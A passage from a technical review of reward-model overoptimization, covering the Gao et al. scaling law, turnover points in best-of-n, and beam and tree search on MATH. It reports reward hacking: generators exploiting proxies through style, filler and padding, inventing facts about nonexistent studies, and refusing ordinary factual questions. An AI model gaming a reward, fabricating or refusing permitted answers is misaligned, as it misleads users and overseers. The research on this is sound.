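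The indifference to style disappeared under optimization. Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small generator against a 1.5B version of the Skywork model. On problems outside the training set, the average score of its solutions was 0.64, compared with 0.25 before training. Rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics reduced this to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%. The experiment used a smaller reward model than the editing tests and stronger optimization than best-of-n, but it suggests that edits to ordinary solutions can miss weaknesses that matter under heavy selection.

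Different reward models have different weak points. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested changing the position of steps and padding solutions with restatements of earlier steps. Position changes weakened the link between score and correctness most for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, while padding weakened it most for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. With Math-Shepherd, position changes raised the scores of corrupted solutions but left those of correct solutions about the same. In the analysis of Yano and colleagues, this kind of change eventually puts wrong answers at the top.

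These studies mostly measure how single scores respond to edits, so they don't show how much of the fall in best-of-n any one feature causes. Gui and colleagues examined the top-ranked wrong answers in code generation, where their audit of real reward models found the clearest problems. These answers were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be syntactically valid, to define the requested function and to include a description of what it does. They looked polished, but this doesn't prove that the polish caused their high scores.

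In another experiment, they kept a fixed set of 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and changed only what the reward model was shown. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given the question and answer in the usual chat format, accuracy showed no clear fall. When it was given only the answer, presented as a user's message, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. Answers in the top 1% of scores were correct more often than average with the usual format, but less often than average with the answer alone. The clear fall disappeared when the researchers restored the chat format and put "[Question omitted]" in place of the question, so the unfamiliar format may have caused much of the fall.

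## How does the turnover point depend on the reward model's size and training data?

The most systematic measurements of the turnover point come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published in 2022. They varied the size of the reward model, the amount of its training data and the size of the generator, then fitted one short formula to the resulting best-of-n curves. The formula predicts how far the turnover point moves when a reward model improves. Other groups have since repeated parts of the experiment with newer models.

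### A gold judge and smaller proxies

Gao and colleagues used a 6B-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold reward model, in place of human judges. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompt with a 1.2B GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions, and always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

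They then ran best-of-n with each proxy. They scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1 and to average 0 on the generator's answers.

One prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the single answer rambled about mussels and had a gold score of −0.52. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, although the proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Curves for single questions are often this erratic, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

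### Measuring selection in nats

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence instead of n. Compared with a single draw, best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of an answer at quantile u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the earlier expression, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

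For a large pool of n candidates, KL is close to ln n − 1. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of how rare the selected answer is. The best of 1,000 candidates is roughly a one-in-a-thousand answer, which corresponds to a KL of 5.9 nats. With 60,000 candidates, KL is still only 10.0 nats.

The calculation assumes that no two candidates tie. If the generator often writes the same answer twice, selection changes the distribution less than the formula indicates. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound.

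### The law and its peak

With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score under best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how fast the curve bends down. The square root is a natural choice because the maximum of n Gaussian scores grows roughly as √(2 ln n), which is nearly proportional to d in large pools. If all errors were Gaussian and independent of quality, the true score would rise in nearly a straight line, and β would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on unusual answers.

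The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks where

d* = α/(2β), with height R(d*) = α²/(4β).

The peak is at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²) nats. The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, where the selected answers are no better than single samples. This point is at twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

The team chose the form of this formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, before running best-of-n with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well. The test was less demanding than it may seem from the sixtyfold increase in candidates, though, because d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because it makes the true score fall forever, whereas the actual score can't drop below that of the worst answer the generator writes.

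### What the law implies for the number of candidates

A moderate change in d* corresponds to a very large change in n. The following table shows where the law would move three possible turnover points if β were smaller and α stayed the same. The figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Original turnover point | With β reduced by 20% | With β halved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 candidates | 6 | 34 |
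| 16 candidates | 47 | about 4,200 |
| 64 candidates | about 390 | about 890,000 |

In the middle row, the peak at 16 candidates corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. Halving β doubles d*, which quadruples the KL divergence at the peak to 7.34 nats, or about 4,200 candidates. It also doubles the height of the peak. With the original β, using 4,200 candidates would erase the entire gain from selection.

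This sensitivity makes turnover points hard to compare across experiments. Two studies whose reward models differ only slightly may find peaks at 16 and 47 candidates. The curve is also flat near its top, so the exact location of the peak matters less. If the peak is at 16, the law gives at least 95% of the maximum gain for any pool of 8 to 41 candidates.

### Larger proxies, more data and a larger generator

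In the main experiment, the researchers varied only the size of the proxy, keeping the generator and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. Both α and β changed smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and achieved better gold scores. Under the law, the KL divergence at the peak equals the height of the peak divided by β, so a larger proxy, with its higher peak and smaller β, should also turn over later.

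The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and best-of-n gained little from them. Beyond that, more data improved all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons to pass that threshold, but this result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and, according to the paper, may be an artifact of the experimental setup.

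Training the proxy on more comparisons improved gold scores, but repeating the same comparisons did not. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean trend in α and β as the dataset grew, so their law doesn't predict how far a given amount of extra data moves the turnover point.

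They also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They compared test loss with the gold score at n = 1,000 across many combinations of size and data, and describe the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, a developer could estimate a reward model's robustness from its loss on held-out comparisons, which takes little compute to measure.

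Changing the generator had little effect on the turnover point. The team compared the 1.2B generator with a 6B one, using both a 12M and a 3B proxy. The larger generator started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which for best-of-n means almost the same number of candidates. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly identical for the two generators. This doesn't conflict with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that a large generator with a small verifier outperforms a small generator with a large verifier, because that finding concerns accuracy at a given pool size.

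### How far these results carry over

The synthetic judge is the main weakness. The gold and proxy models are both GPT-3 models and may share some mistakes. If both overrate an answer, the experiment misses a loss in quality that people would notice. In the riddle above, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the answers people choose when labeling and what they actually want.

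The labels were also unrealistically consistent, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. Human labelers disagree, especially about answers of similar quality. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier, so they went back to fixed labels. They used only one set of instructions and two sizes of generator. They saw visually similar curves with WebGPT's long answers but did not publish a full study of them.

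### Repeating the experiment with newer models

The closest recent counterpart is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). Their gold model has 70B parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers from a 4B Qwen3 generator, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the largest average gain in gold score at any pool size.

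This peak gain rose roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With the 0.6B proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, because log M and √(log M) have similar shapes over this range. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.42, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34. Each tenfold increase in data therefore raises the peak gain by slightly less than the one before.

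Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, which Gao and colleagues had left out. They drew each label at random with probabilities based on the gold scores, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The same relation still explained 95% of the variation for the 0.6B proxy and 96% for the 1.7B one.

Their explanation treats the comparisons as a limited stock of information. In a simplified model where true quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

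σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. p represents how well comparisons on one prompt inform choices on another. Stronger selection can still help while K is the smaller term. Beyond that point, the data contain no further information about which answers are best.

For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so this upper bound allows the largest useful pool to grow in proportion to M. In one constructed case, it grows with √M. Together, these results suggest that ten times as much data justifies about three to ten times as many candidates. This range assumes ideal use of the data. An ideal proxy would level off once the information ran out, but a trained one may start to fall sooner.

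Aouad and colleagues measured the height of the peak but not its location, and they did not fit α and β. Their experiment therefore confirms that data limits what selection can achieve, but doesn't test the turnover points that the 2022 law implies. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

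### Same size and data, different reward models

A reward model's pretrained base can matter as much as the number of comparisons used to train it. Wang and colleagues trained proxies of one to two billion parameters from three model families on the same data. With 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen proxy agreed with the gold label on 86.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 79.7% for the Llama proxy and 78.6% for the OLMo proxy. The Qwen proxy needed only 3,000 comparisons to reach about 79.5%.

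They then trained generators by reinforcement learning, using Qwen and Llama proxies of equal accuracy. For best-of-n, this is only indirect evidence on the hypothesis that equally accurate proxies are equally robust, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n look alike at the same proxy score but not at the same KL divergence. With a Qwen generator, the share of the gain in proxy score that the gold score did not match was 41% for the Qwen proxy and 43% for the Llama proxy. With a Llama generator, the shares were 61% and 66%. The two proxies were about equally exploitable, as the hypothesis predicts, and the choice of generator made a larger difference.

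But the two proxies overrated different behaviors, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Generators trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

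Wang and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 256 candidates to test whether a proxy favors answers from its own model family. It did, by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but this bias was already present with one candidate and barely grew with n.

A reward model's behavior under selection evidently depends on its training method as well as its parameter count and the number of comparisons it learns from. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three kinds of reward model learned from the same 40,000 comparisons and then selected from up to 405 candidates. The answers selected by the standard kind had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. *APLOT* (2025) changes the training objective of an 8B proxy and reports that its gold score rose over the whole range tested. Both papers evaluate methods they propose, so independent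 tests would be more convincing.

The choice of training pairs is another factor. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze the common practice of having a labeler pick the best of N answers, then pairing it with one of the others. A larger N makes the difference within each pair clearer but leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers to connect the ranking. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, a smaller N when generating answers is the bottleneck, and shaping the pool of answers to sharpen the distinctions that matter most in use. For heavy best-of-n, those are distinctions among answers that already score highly. They did not measure how the choice of pairs changes the turnover point.

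### Process reward models and verifiers

In mathematics, most evidence on reward model size concerns accuracy at a given pool size. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trained process reward models from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters. Accuracy on math problems rose with model size, but more slowly at larger sizes. During training, accuracy stayed flat at first, then jumped, then climbed gradually. This resembles the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw with small datasets, although Chen and colleagues measured training steps, not the amount of distinct data.

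They also compared reward models trained on 400,000 examples from each of three datasets. One had human step labels, another automatic labels, and the third combined both sources and kept only examples on which several language models agreed about where the error was. The combined set produced the best reward model at every candidate pool size tested. Accuracy rose with pool size for all three, and they report no fall. They describe their baselines in terms of eight samples, so the pools may have been too small for a late fall to appear.

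Their mathematics-trained model also worked on code. With a 7B generator, selection by the mathematics model solved 22.6% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 18.7% for a model trained on code and 15.6% for majority voting. With a stronger reasoning generator, however, majority voting slightly outperformed both models on another code benchmark. A reward model can therefore help outside the field it was trained on, but the benefit depends on the generator and the task.

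Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared best-of-n using a trained verifier with generators that had only learned to imitate correct solutions. The verifier's advantage grew as they increased both the computation per problem and the verifier's training data. In their theory, the data must also grow at least in proportion to the number of tokens allowed per problem. This agrees with the view that a larger search needs a better-trained reward model, but they did not look for a turnover point.

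### Do benchmark scores predict best-of-n results?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark that tests whether it ranks a good answer above bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores on it correlated at 0.87 with the same reward models' best-of-n performance on other tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar association for best-of-n on code and mathematics with a 13B generator.

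*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a much weaker relation for individual users' preferences. The rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for two others. The reported coefficients are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the paper ranked six reward models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.26 is hard to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear whether personal preferences are harder to predict.

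A correlation with best-of-n performance is also little help in finding where performance peaks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by recording the whole curve up to 32 candidates. It uses answers from four generators on five benchmarks with checkable answers, and records each reward model's highest accuracy and its accuracy at 32 candidates. The highest accuracy barely reflects overoptimization, since a later fall doesn't change it. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, many of the reward models overoptimized within 32 candidates.

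Their results also show how much a reward model's accuracy varies by task. One 7B reward model, internLM2, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 73% of the time in mathematics but only 44% of the time on MBPP-Plus, a difference that an average over subjects would hide. When this rate is below 50%, letting the reward model choose between two candidates tends to produce fewer correct answers than sampling just one, so the curve may never rise.

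Size did not reliably predict scores across model families. A 340B reward model averaged 61% in these comparisons, while two 8B models averaged 61% and 64%. Within one family, a 70B version scored 69% and its 8B counterpart 62%. *RM-R1* (2025) likewise notes that some 7B and 8B reward models outperform 20B and 27B ones from the same developers, although its own reward models, which write out their reasoning first, improved steadily from 7B to 32B. The smooth effect of size in the 2022 experiment therefore seems to depend on keeping everything else the same.

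Even within one family, a reward model that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may not give better results under heavy optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained models with 0.6B to 14B parameters to judge creative writing. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but generators trained with the verdict-only judges had better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4B judges and generators, the generator trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

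Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Their ratings also depend on a learned 32B judge, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Larger judges helped substantially, including judges larger than the generator. The experiment used repeated training instead of best-of-n, and repeated training exposes a judge to answers further from those it was trained on.

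### Perfect and nearly perfect ranking

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Such a model orders every pair of answers as the true measure does, so the candidate with the highest proxy score is the best one in the pool, and the true score never falls as the pool grows.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so squeezing them together makes no difference to it, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues took a perfectly accurate reward model and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. A generator trained with it improved more slowly than generators trained with far less accurate reward models. Accuracy therefore matters more for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, provided that developers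 measure it on the relevant answers.

In the same experiments, one reward model ranked 76% of pairs correctly on answers from a standard dataset but only 59% on answers from the generator it was meant to guide. Another, trained on that generator's answers, ranked 63% correctly on the standard dataset and 66% on the generator's answers. Choosing between them by accuracy on the standard dataset would favor the first model, although the second is more accurate on the kind of answers it would rank in best-of-n with that generator.

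The guarantee also disappears if the reward model wrongly places even a very small fraction of answers at the top of its ranking. Suppose it orders all answers correctly except the worst 0.1%, which it places at the top. It still ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, but with 1,000 candidates, best-of-n would usually return one of those worst answers.

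## Do beam search and tree search turn over sooner than best-of-n?

Best-of-n uses the reward model once, to rank complete answers. Beam search and tree search also use its scores to decide which unfinished solutions to continue, so a scoring error can end a promising solution early. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made the first systematic comparison of these methods. On the easier problems, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, while best-of-n with the same reward model did not. Later experiments with learned reward models have found less evidence of an early fall, but many tested only small budgets.

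### How the searches work

Beam search needs a score for an unfinished solution, or *prefix*. In the experiments of Snell and colleagues, the process reward model estimates the probability that the generator will reach the correct answer if it continues from that prefix. With a budget of N and M continuations per prefix, the search runs as follows:

1. The generator writes N versions of the first step.
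2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the N/M with the highest scores.
3. The generator writes M versions of the next step for each prefix that remains, which makes N candidates again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed.
5. Weighted best-of-n chooses the final answer from the N solutions.

Beam search generates about as much text as best-of-n does when sampling N independent solutions, so N can serve as the budget for both. The narrowest version of beam search, greedy step search, keeps only one prefix at a time.

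To score a candidate step, lookahead search has the generator continue it for up to k more steps, always choosing the most likely next token, and uses the reward model's score at the end of that continuation. Beam search is the special case k = 0. To account for the extra steps in lookahead search, Snell and colleagues count it as using N × (k + 1) samples.

Other searches keep the whole tree of prefixes. Best-first search extends the highest-scoring prefix found so far. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) starts each round at the question and follows promising branches, with some preference for branches it has rarely tried. At the end of the branch it adds new steps, and the generator completes a solution from there. The search then uses that solution's score to update the average score of every step that led to it.

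### Why selecting at every step presses harder

KL divergence gives a rough measure of how much more optimization pressure step search applies than best-of-n. Suppose greedy step search picks the best of four versions of each step in a ten-step solution. Each choice has a KL divergence of ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 nats, so ten choices add up to 6.4 nats. Best-of-n needs about 1,600 complete solutions to reach the same divergence, while step search generates only as much text as four complete solutions. With 16 versions of each step, the total is 18.4 nats, which would take best-of-n about 250 million solutions.

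These figures probably overstate the risk of overoptimization. Two versions of a step often differ only in wording, and choosing between them changes the distribution of answers without affecting their quality. Repeated steps also make the true divergence smaller. And two methods can overoptimize by different amounts at the same divergence, as best-of-n and reinforcement learning do.

A large beam may also contain little variety. With N = 256 and M = 4, the search keeps 64 prefixes in each round. If the continuations of one first step always score highest, prefixes beginning with that step fill one of the 64 places in the first round, four in the second, 16 in the third and all 64 in the fourth. Every remaining solution then begins with the same step, selected from 256 candidates. A larger budget makes it more likely that this step was selected because of an extreme scoring error.

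Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyze how errors accumulate over a solution. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. The reward model's score is the prefix's true value plus a bounded bias and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Greedy step search goes wrong if any non-viable candidate outscores all the viable ones. With v viable and w non-viable candidates, the probability of this is at least

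Φ(a)^v × [1 − Φ(a + g)^w]

for any choice of a. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and g is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over a non-viable one before the noise, in units of σ. The first factor is the probability that all the viable candidates stay below a cutoff, and the second is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate exceeds it.

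Suppose g is 1 and there are 16 candidates. The search goes wrong at this step at least 4% of the time if eight candidates are viable, and at least 30% of the time if only two are. The same reward model is therefore much less safe with a weak generator. The risks also compound, because the search can't return to a prefix it has dropped. After ten steps, the chance of still having a viable prefix is at most 66% if the risk at each step is 4%, and at most 3% if it is 30%.

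Generating more candidates per step makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also creates more non-viable candidates that could rank first because of noise in their scores. Keeping several prefixes helps because the search then loses its last viable prefix only if enough non-viable ones outscore it to fill the beam. The distinction between viable and non-viable is a simplification, because a language model can correct an earlier mistake.

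Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem. If the reward model underrates the second step of a correct solution, the solution can still be selected on its final score. Early scores are also less reliable. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports that the correlation between a 7B process reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps before the end.

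Beam search can do badly even if the reward model estimates the generator's chance of success perfectly. Suppose one first step leads to the correct answer 50% of the time, whatever the second step is. Another leads to it only 40% of the time on average, but half of its possible second steps succeed 80% of the time and the other half never do. A search that keeps one prefix chooses the 50% step and has a 50% chance of success. If it had kept the other, it could have picked a good second step and had a chance of almost 80%.

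*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a more extreme example, also without estimation errors. In it, beam search discards every solution with one particular beginning by the halfway point unless the beam is exponentially wide, and it can do substantially worse than methods that sample solutions in proportion to their reward. Beam search may therefore fall behind best-of-n for reasons unrelated to overrated answers.

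### The comparison on MATH

Snell and colleagues used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, as the generator and tested it on 500 competition problems from MATH. They first trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset from Lightman and colleagues in which humans labeled the steps of solutions written by GPT-4. Even best-of-n easily exploited this reward model's errors. Snell and colleagues suspect distribution shift, with PaLM 2's solutions too different from GPT-4's.

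They therefore made new labels from PaLM 2's own solutions. They sampled 16 solutions per question and had PaLM 2 finish each one 16 times from every step. They labeled each step with the share of those completions that were correct. The resulting reward model outperformed an outcome reward model built on the same base, and its lead grew with the number of samples. It was less effective on solutions from a version of PaLM 2 that they had fine-tuned to revise its own answers. They again attribute this to distribution shift.

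The team compared beam search and lookahead search with weighted best-of-n, which used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. They ran beam search with M = 4 and M = √N, and lookahead search with k = 3 at both values of M and k = 1 at M = √N. Budgets went up to 256 samples.

Snell and colleagues found that beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than both at the same budget. They think that search was probably exploiting errors in the reward model.

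They then sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts, and compared beam search (M = 4) with best-of-n at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, but best-of-n did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

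Snell and colleagues suggest that the reward model already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so optimizing further mainly amplifies its responses to irrelevant features. On harder problems, the generator rarely finds the correct answer on its own, and search can guide it there.

They also used the groups to choose a search method for each problem. With 16 samples, this nearly matched best-of-n with 64. At larger budgets, some of the benefit disappeared when they estimated difficulty from the reward model's scores instead of the answer key. The comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty.

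Some of the solutions that beam search found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. In one published example, the problem asks how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given two exchange rates. The solution reaches the answer, 40, with a score of 0.92, then adds lines such as "And we're done!", which also score about 0.9. Because the answer is correct, this example shows that the reward model gives high scores to filler, but not that filler reduces accuracy. Overly short solutions are a more direct threat to accuracy, since they may leave out necessary work.

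Another published example shows that an early score can be a poor predictor of whether a solution will be correct. The task is to find a point on a line equally far from two given points. The second and third steps of the solution each score only 0.01, but it reaches the correct point, (8, −2), and finishes with a score of 0.39. A search would keep such a solution only if its competitors scored even lower at those steps.

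### Does stronger search overoptimize more?

Snell and colleagues see the poor results of lookahead search as a sign that it exploits the reward model, since it is the most powerful of the three methods. But they also mention the extra computation it needs, and the two explanations are hard to separate. At a budget of 256 samples, lookahead search with k = 3 has 64 candidates per step, while beam search and best-of-n have 256. It could score every step more accurately than beam search and still do worse because it considers a quarter as many candidates.

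It would help to compare lookahead search and beam search with equal numbers of candidates. If lookahead search is less accurate than beam search when both use 64 candidates, its extra computation can't be the reason. If it is more accurate, the simulations are improving the choice of steps but may not justify the computation they use. The estimate of that computation is also slightly too high near the end of a solution, where the simulation stops early.

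The comparison also depends on the baseline. Weighted best-of-n adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, so a single overrated solution rarely wins. Beam search uses the same rule at the end, but its final solutions often share their early steps. If those steps contain a mistake, many solutions may reach the same wrong answer, which then gets a high total score. Beam search might compare better with plain best-of-n at large budgets, because there a single overrated solution can win.

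The decline on easy problems is better evidence of overoptimization because it appears when beam search is compared with itself at different budgets, so neither the compute used by lookahead nor the choice of baseline can explain it. In this experiment, beam search did turn over sooner than weighted best-of-n on easy problems. But each group had only 100 problems, and the result comes from one generator and one reward model.

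### Repeating the comparison with open models

Snell and colleagues used a closed model and did not release their code. *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a 2024 Hugging Face article by Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush, repeats much of their work with models that anyone can download. The main generator was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta. Beeching and colleagues tested it on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 samples, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

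In this version, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-n overall. It needed 4 samples to match best-of-16 and 16 samples to match best-of-256. Its accuracy reached nearly 55%, and with 32 samples it matched a single answer from the much larger Llama 3.1 8B.

The results by difficulty were closer to the earlier ones. Beam search consistently improved results on the three harder groups, including the hardest, where Snell and colleagues had found little progress with any method. On the easier problems, it tended to do worse than best-of-n and even majority voting, especially with large budgets. This confirms that beam search loses its advantage on easy problems, but the other methods may have overtaken it without its own accuracy falling.

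The Hugging Face team noticed that the search could end up keeping only continuations of a single high-scoring step. To prevent this, they designed *diverse verifier tree search* (DVTS), which splits the budget into N/M independent searches. Each search generates M versions of the first step, keeps the best, generates M continuations of it, keeps the best of those, and so on until the solution is complete. With N = 256 and M = 4, this produces 64 solutions.

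Beam search was better at small budgets, but DVTS overtook it at large ones, with its gains mainly on easy and medium problems. With a larger budget, beam search ranks each prefix against a larger pool, while DVTS still chooses among M candidates at each step but runs more independent searches. The success of DVTS therefore supports the view that competition across the whole beam causes some of beam search's difficulty with easy problems, but it doesn't show whether the lost variety or the overrated steps do more harm.

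Joo and Klabjan also try to preserve variety, but within a single beam. Their method favors prefixes that score well and differ from one another, because similar prefixes are likely to share the same scoring errors. They report that it improves on ordinary search with a process reward model by 17% to 35% on average, without retraining the language model or the reward model.

### A largest useful beam width

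In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how wide a beam should be. Their beam search of width k keeps k prefixes and generates k continuations of each, so every round has n = k² candidates.

They analyze a single round in which exactly one candidate is correct. Its true quality is higher than that of the other n − 1 candidates by Δ, and every score contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate's noise averages zero. But the highest-scoring wrong candidate is the luckiest of n − 1, and extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws, gives it an average bonus of about

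σ√(2 ln(n − 1)).

Search is useful, they argue, only while this bonus is smaller than Δ. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool,

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)),

and the largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down. The limit is very sensitive to the noise because the ratio Δ/σ is squared inside an exponential.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
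| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | about 3,000 | 54 |

The limit depends heavily on the assumption that only one candidate is correct, however many the generator writes. If a fixed share is correct, the largest noise bonus among the correct candidates also grows with the pool. With 10% correct, a pool of 100 has 10 correct and 90 wrong candidates, and the largest bonus among the wrong ones is about 0.9σ higher than the largest among the correct ones. In a pool of 1,000, the difference shrinks to about 0.7σ. This agrees with Gui and colleagues' result that accuracy keeps rising when Gaussian noise is equally large for all answers.

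Even with one correct candidate, accuracy doesn't suddenly collapse at the limit. At Δ/σ = 2.33 and n = 16, the correct candidate has the highest score about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. This is partly because the formula overstates the bonus in small pools. The luckiest of 15 wrong candidates averages 1.74σ above the mean, while the formula gives 2.33σ. Beam search also keeps several candidates, so the correct one doesn't need the highest score.

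Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are pessimistic and describe their result as a lower bound on the safe search width. That description fits the result better than their claim that search degrades beyond this width. The derivation shows why noisy scores make a wide search less reliable, but not the width at which accuracy starts to fall.

Their experiments compare two kinds of score on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark covering ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The first is *perplexity*, which is lower when the generator assigns the text a higher probability, so the search selects for low values. The second comes from Math-Shepherd, a 7B process reward model. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at each beam width.

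| Generator | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math-Shepherd | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Math-Shepherd | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

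With the learned reward model, the experiment found no turnover up to width 4, the largest tested. All three generators did best at that width, and Mistral's dip at width 3 is smaller than the standard error of 3.6 points. Wider beams needed too much compute, because width 4 already took about a week of GPU time for each subject and random seed.

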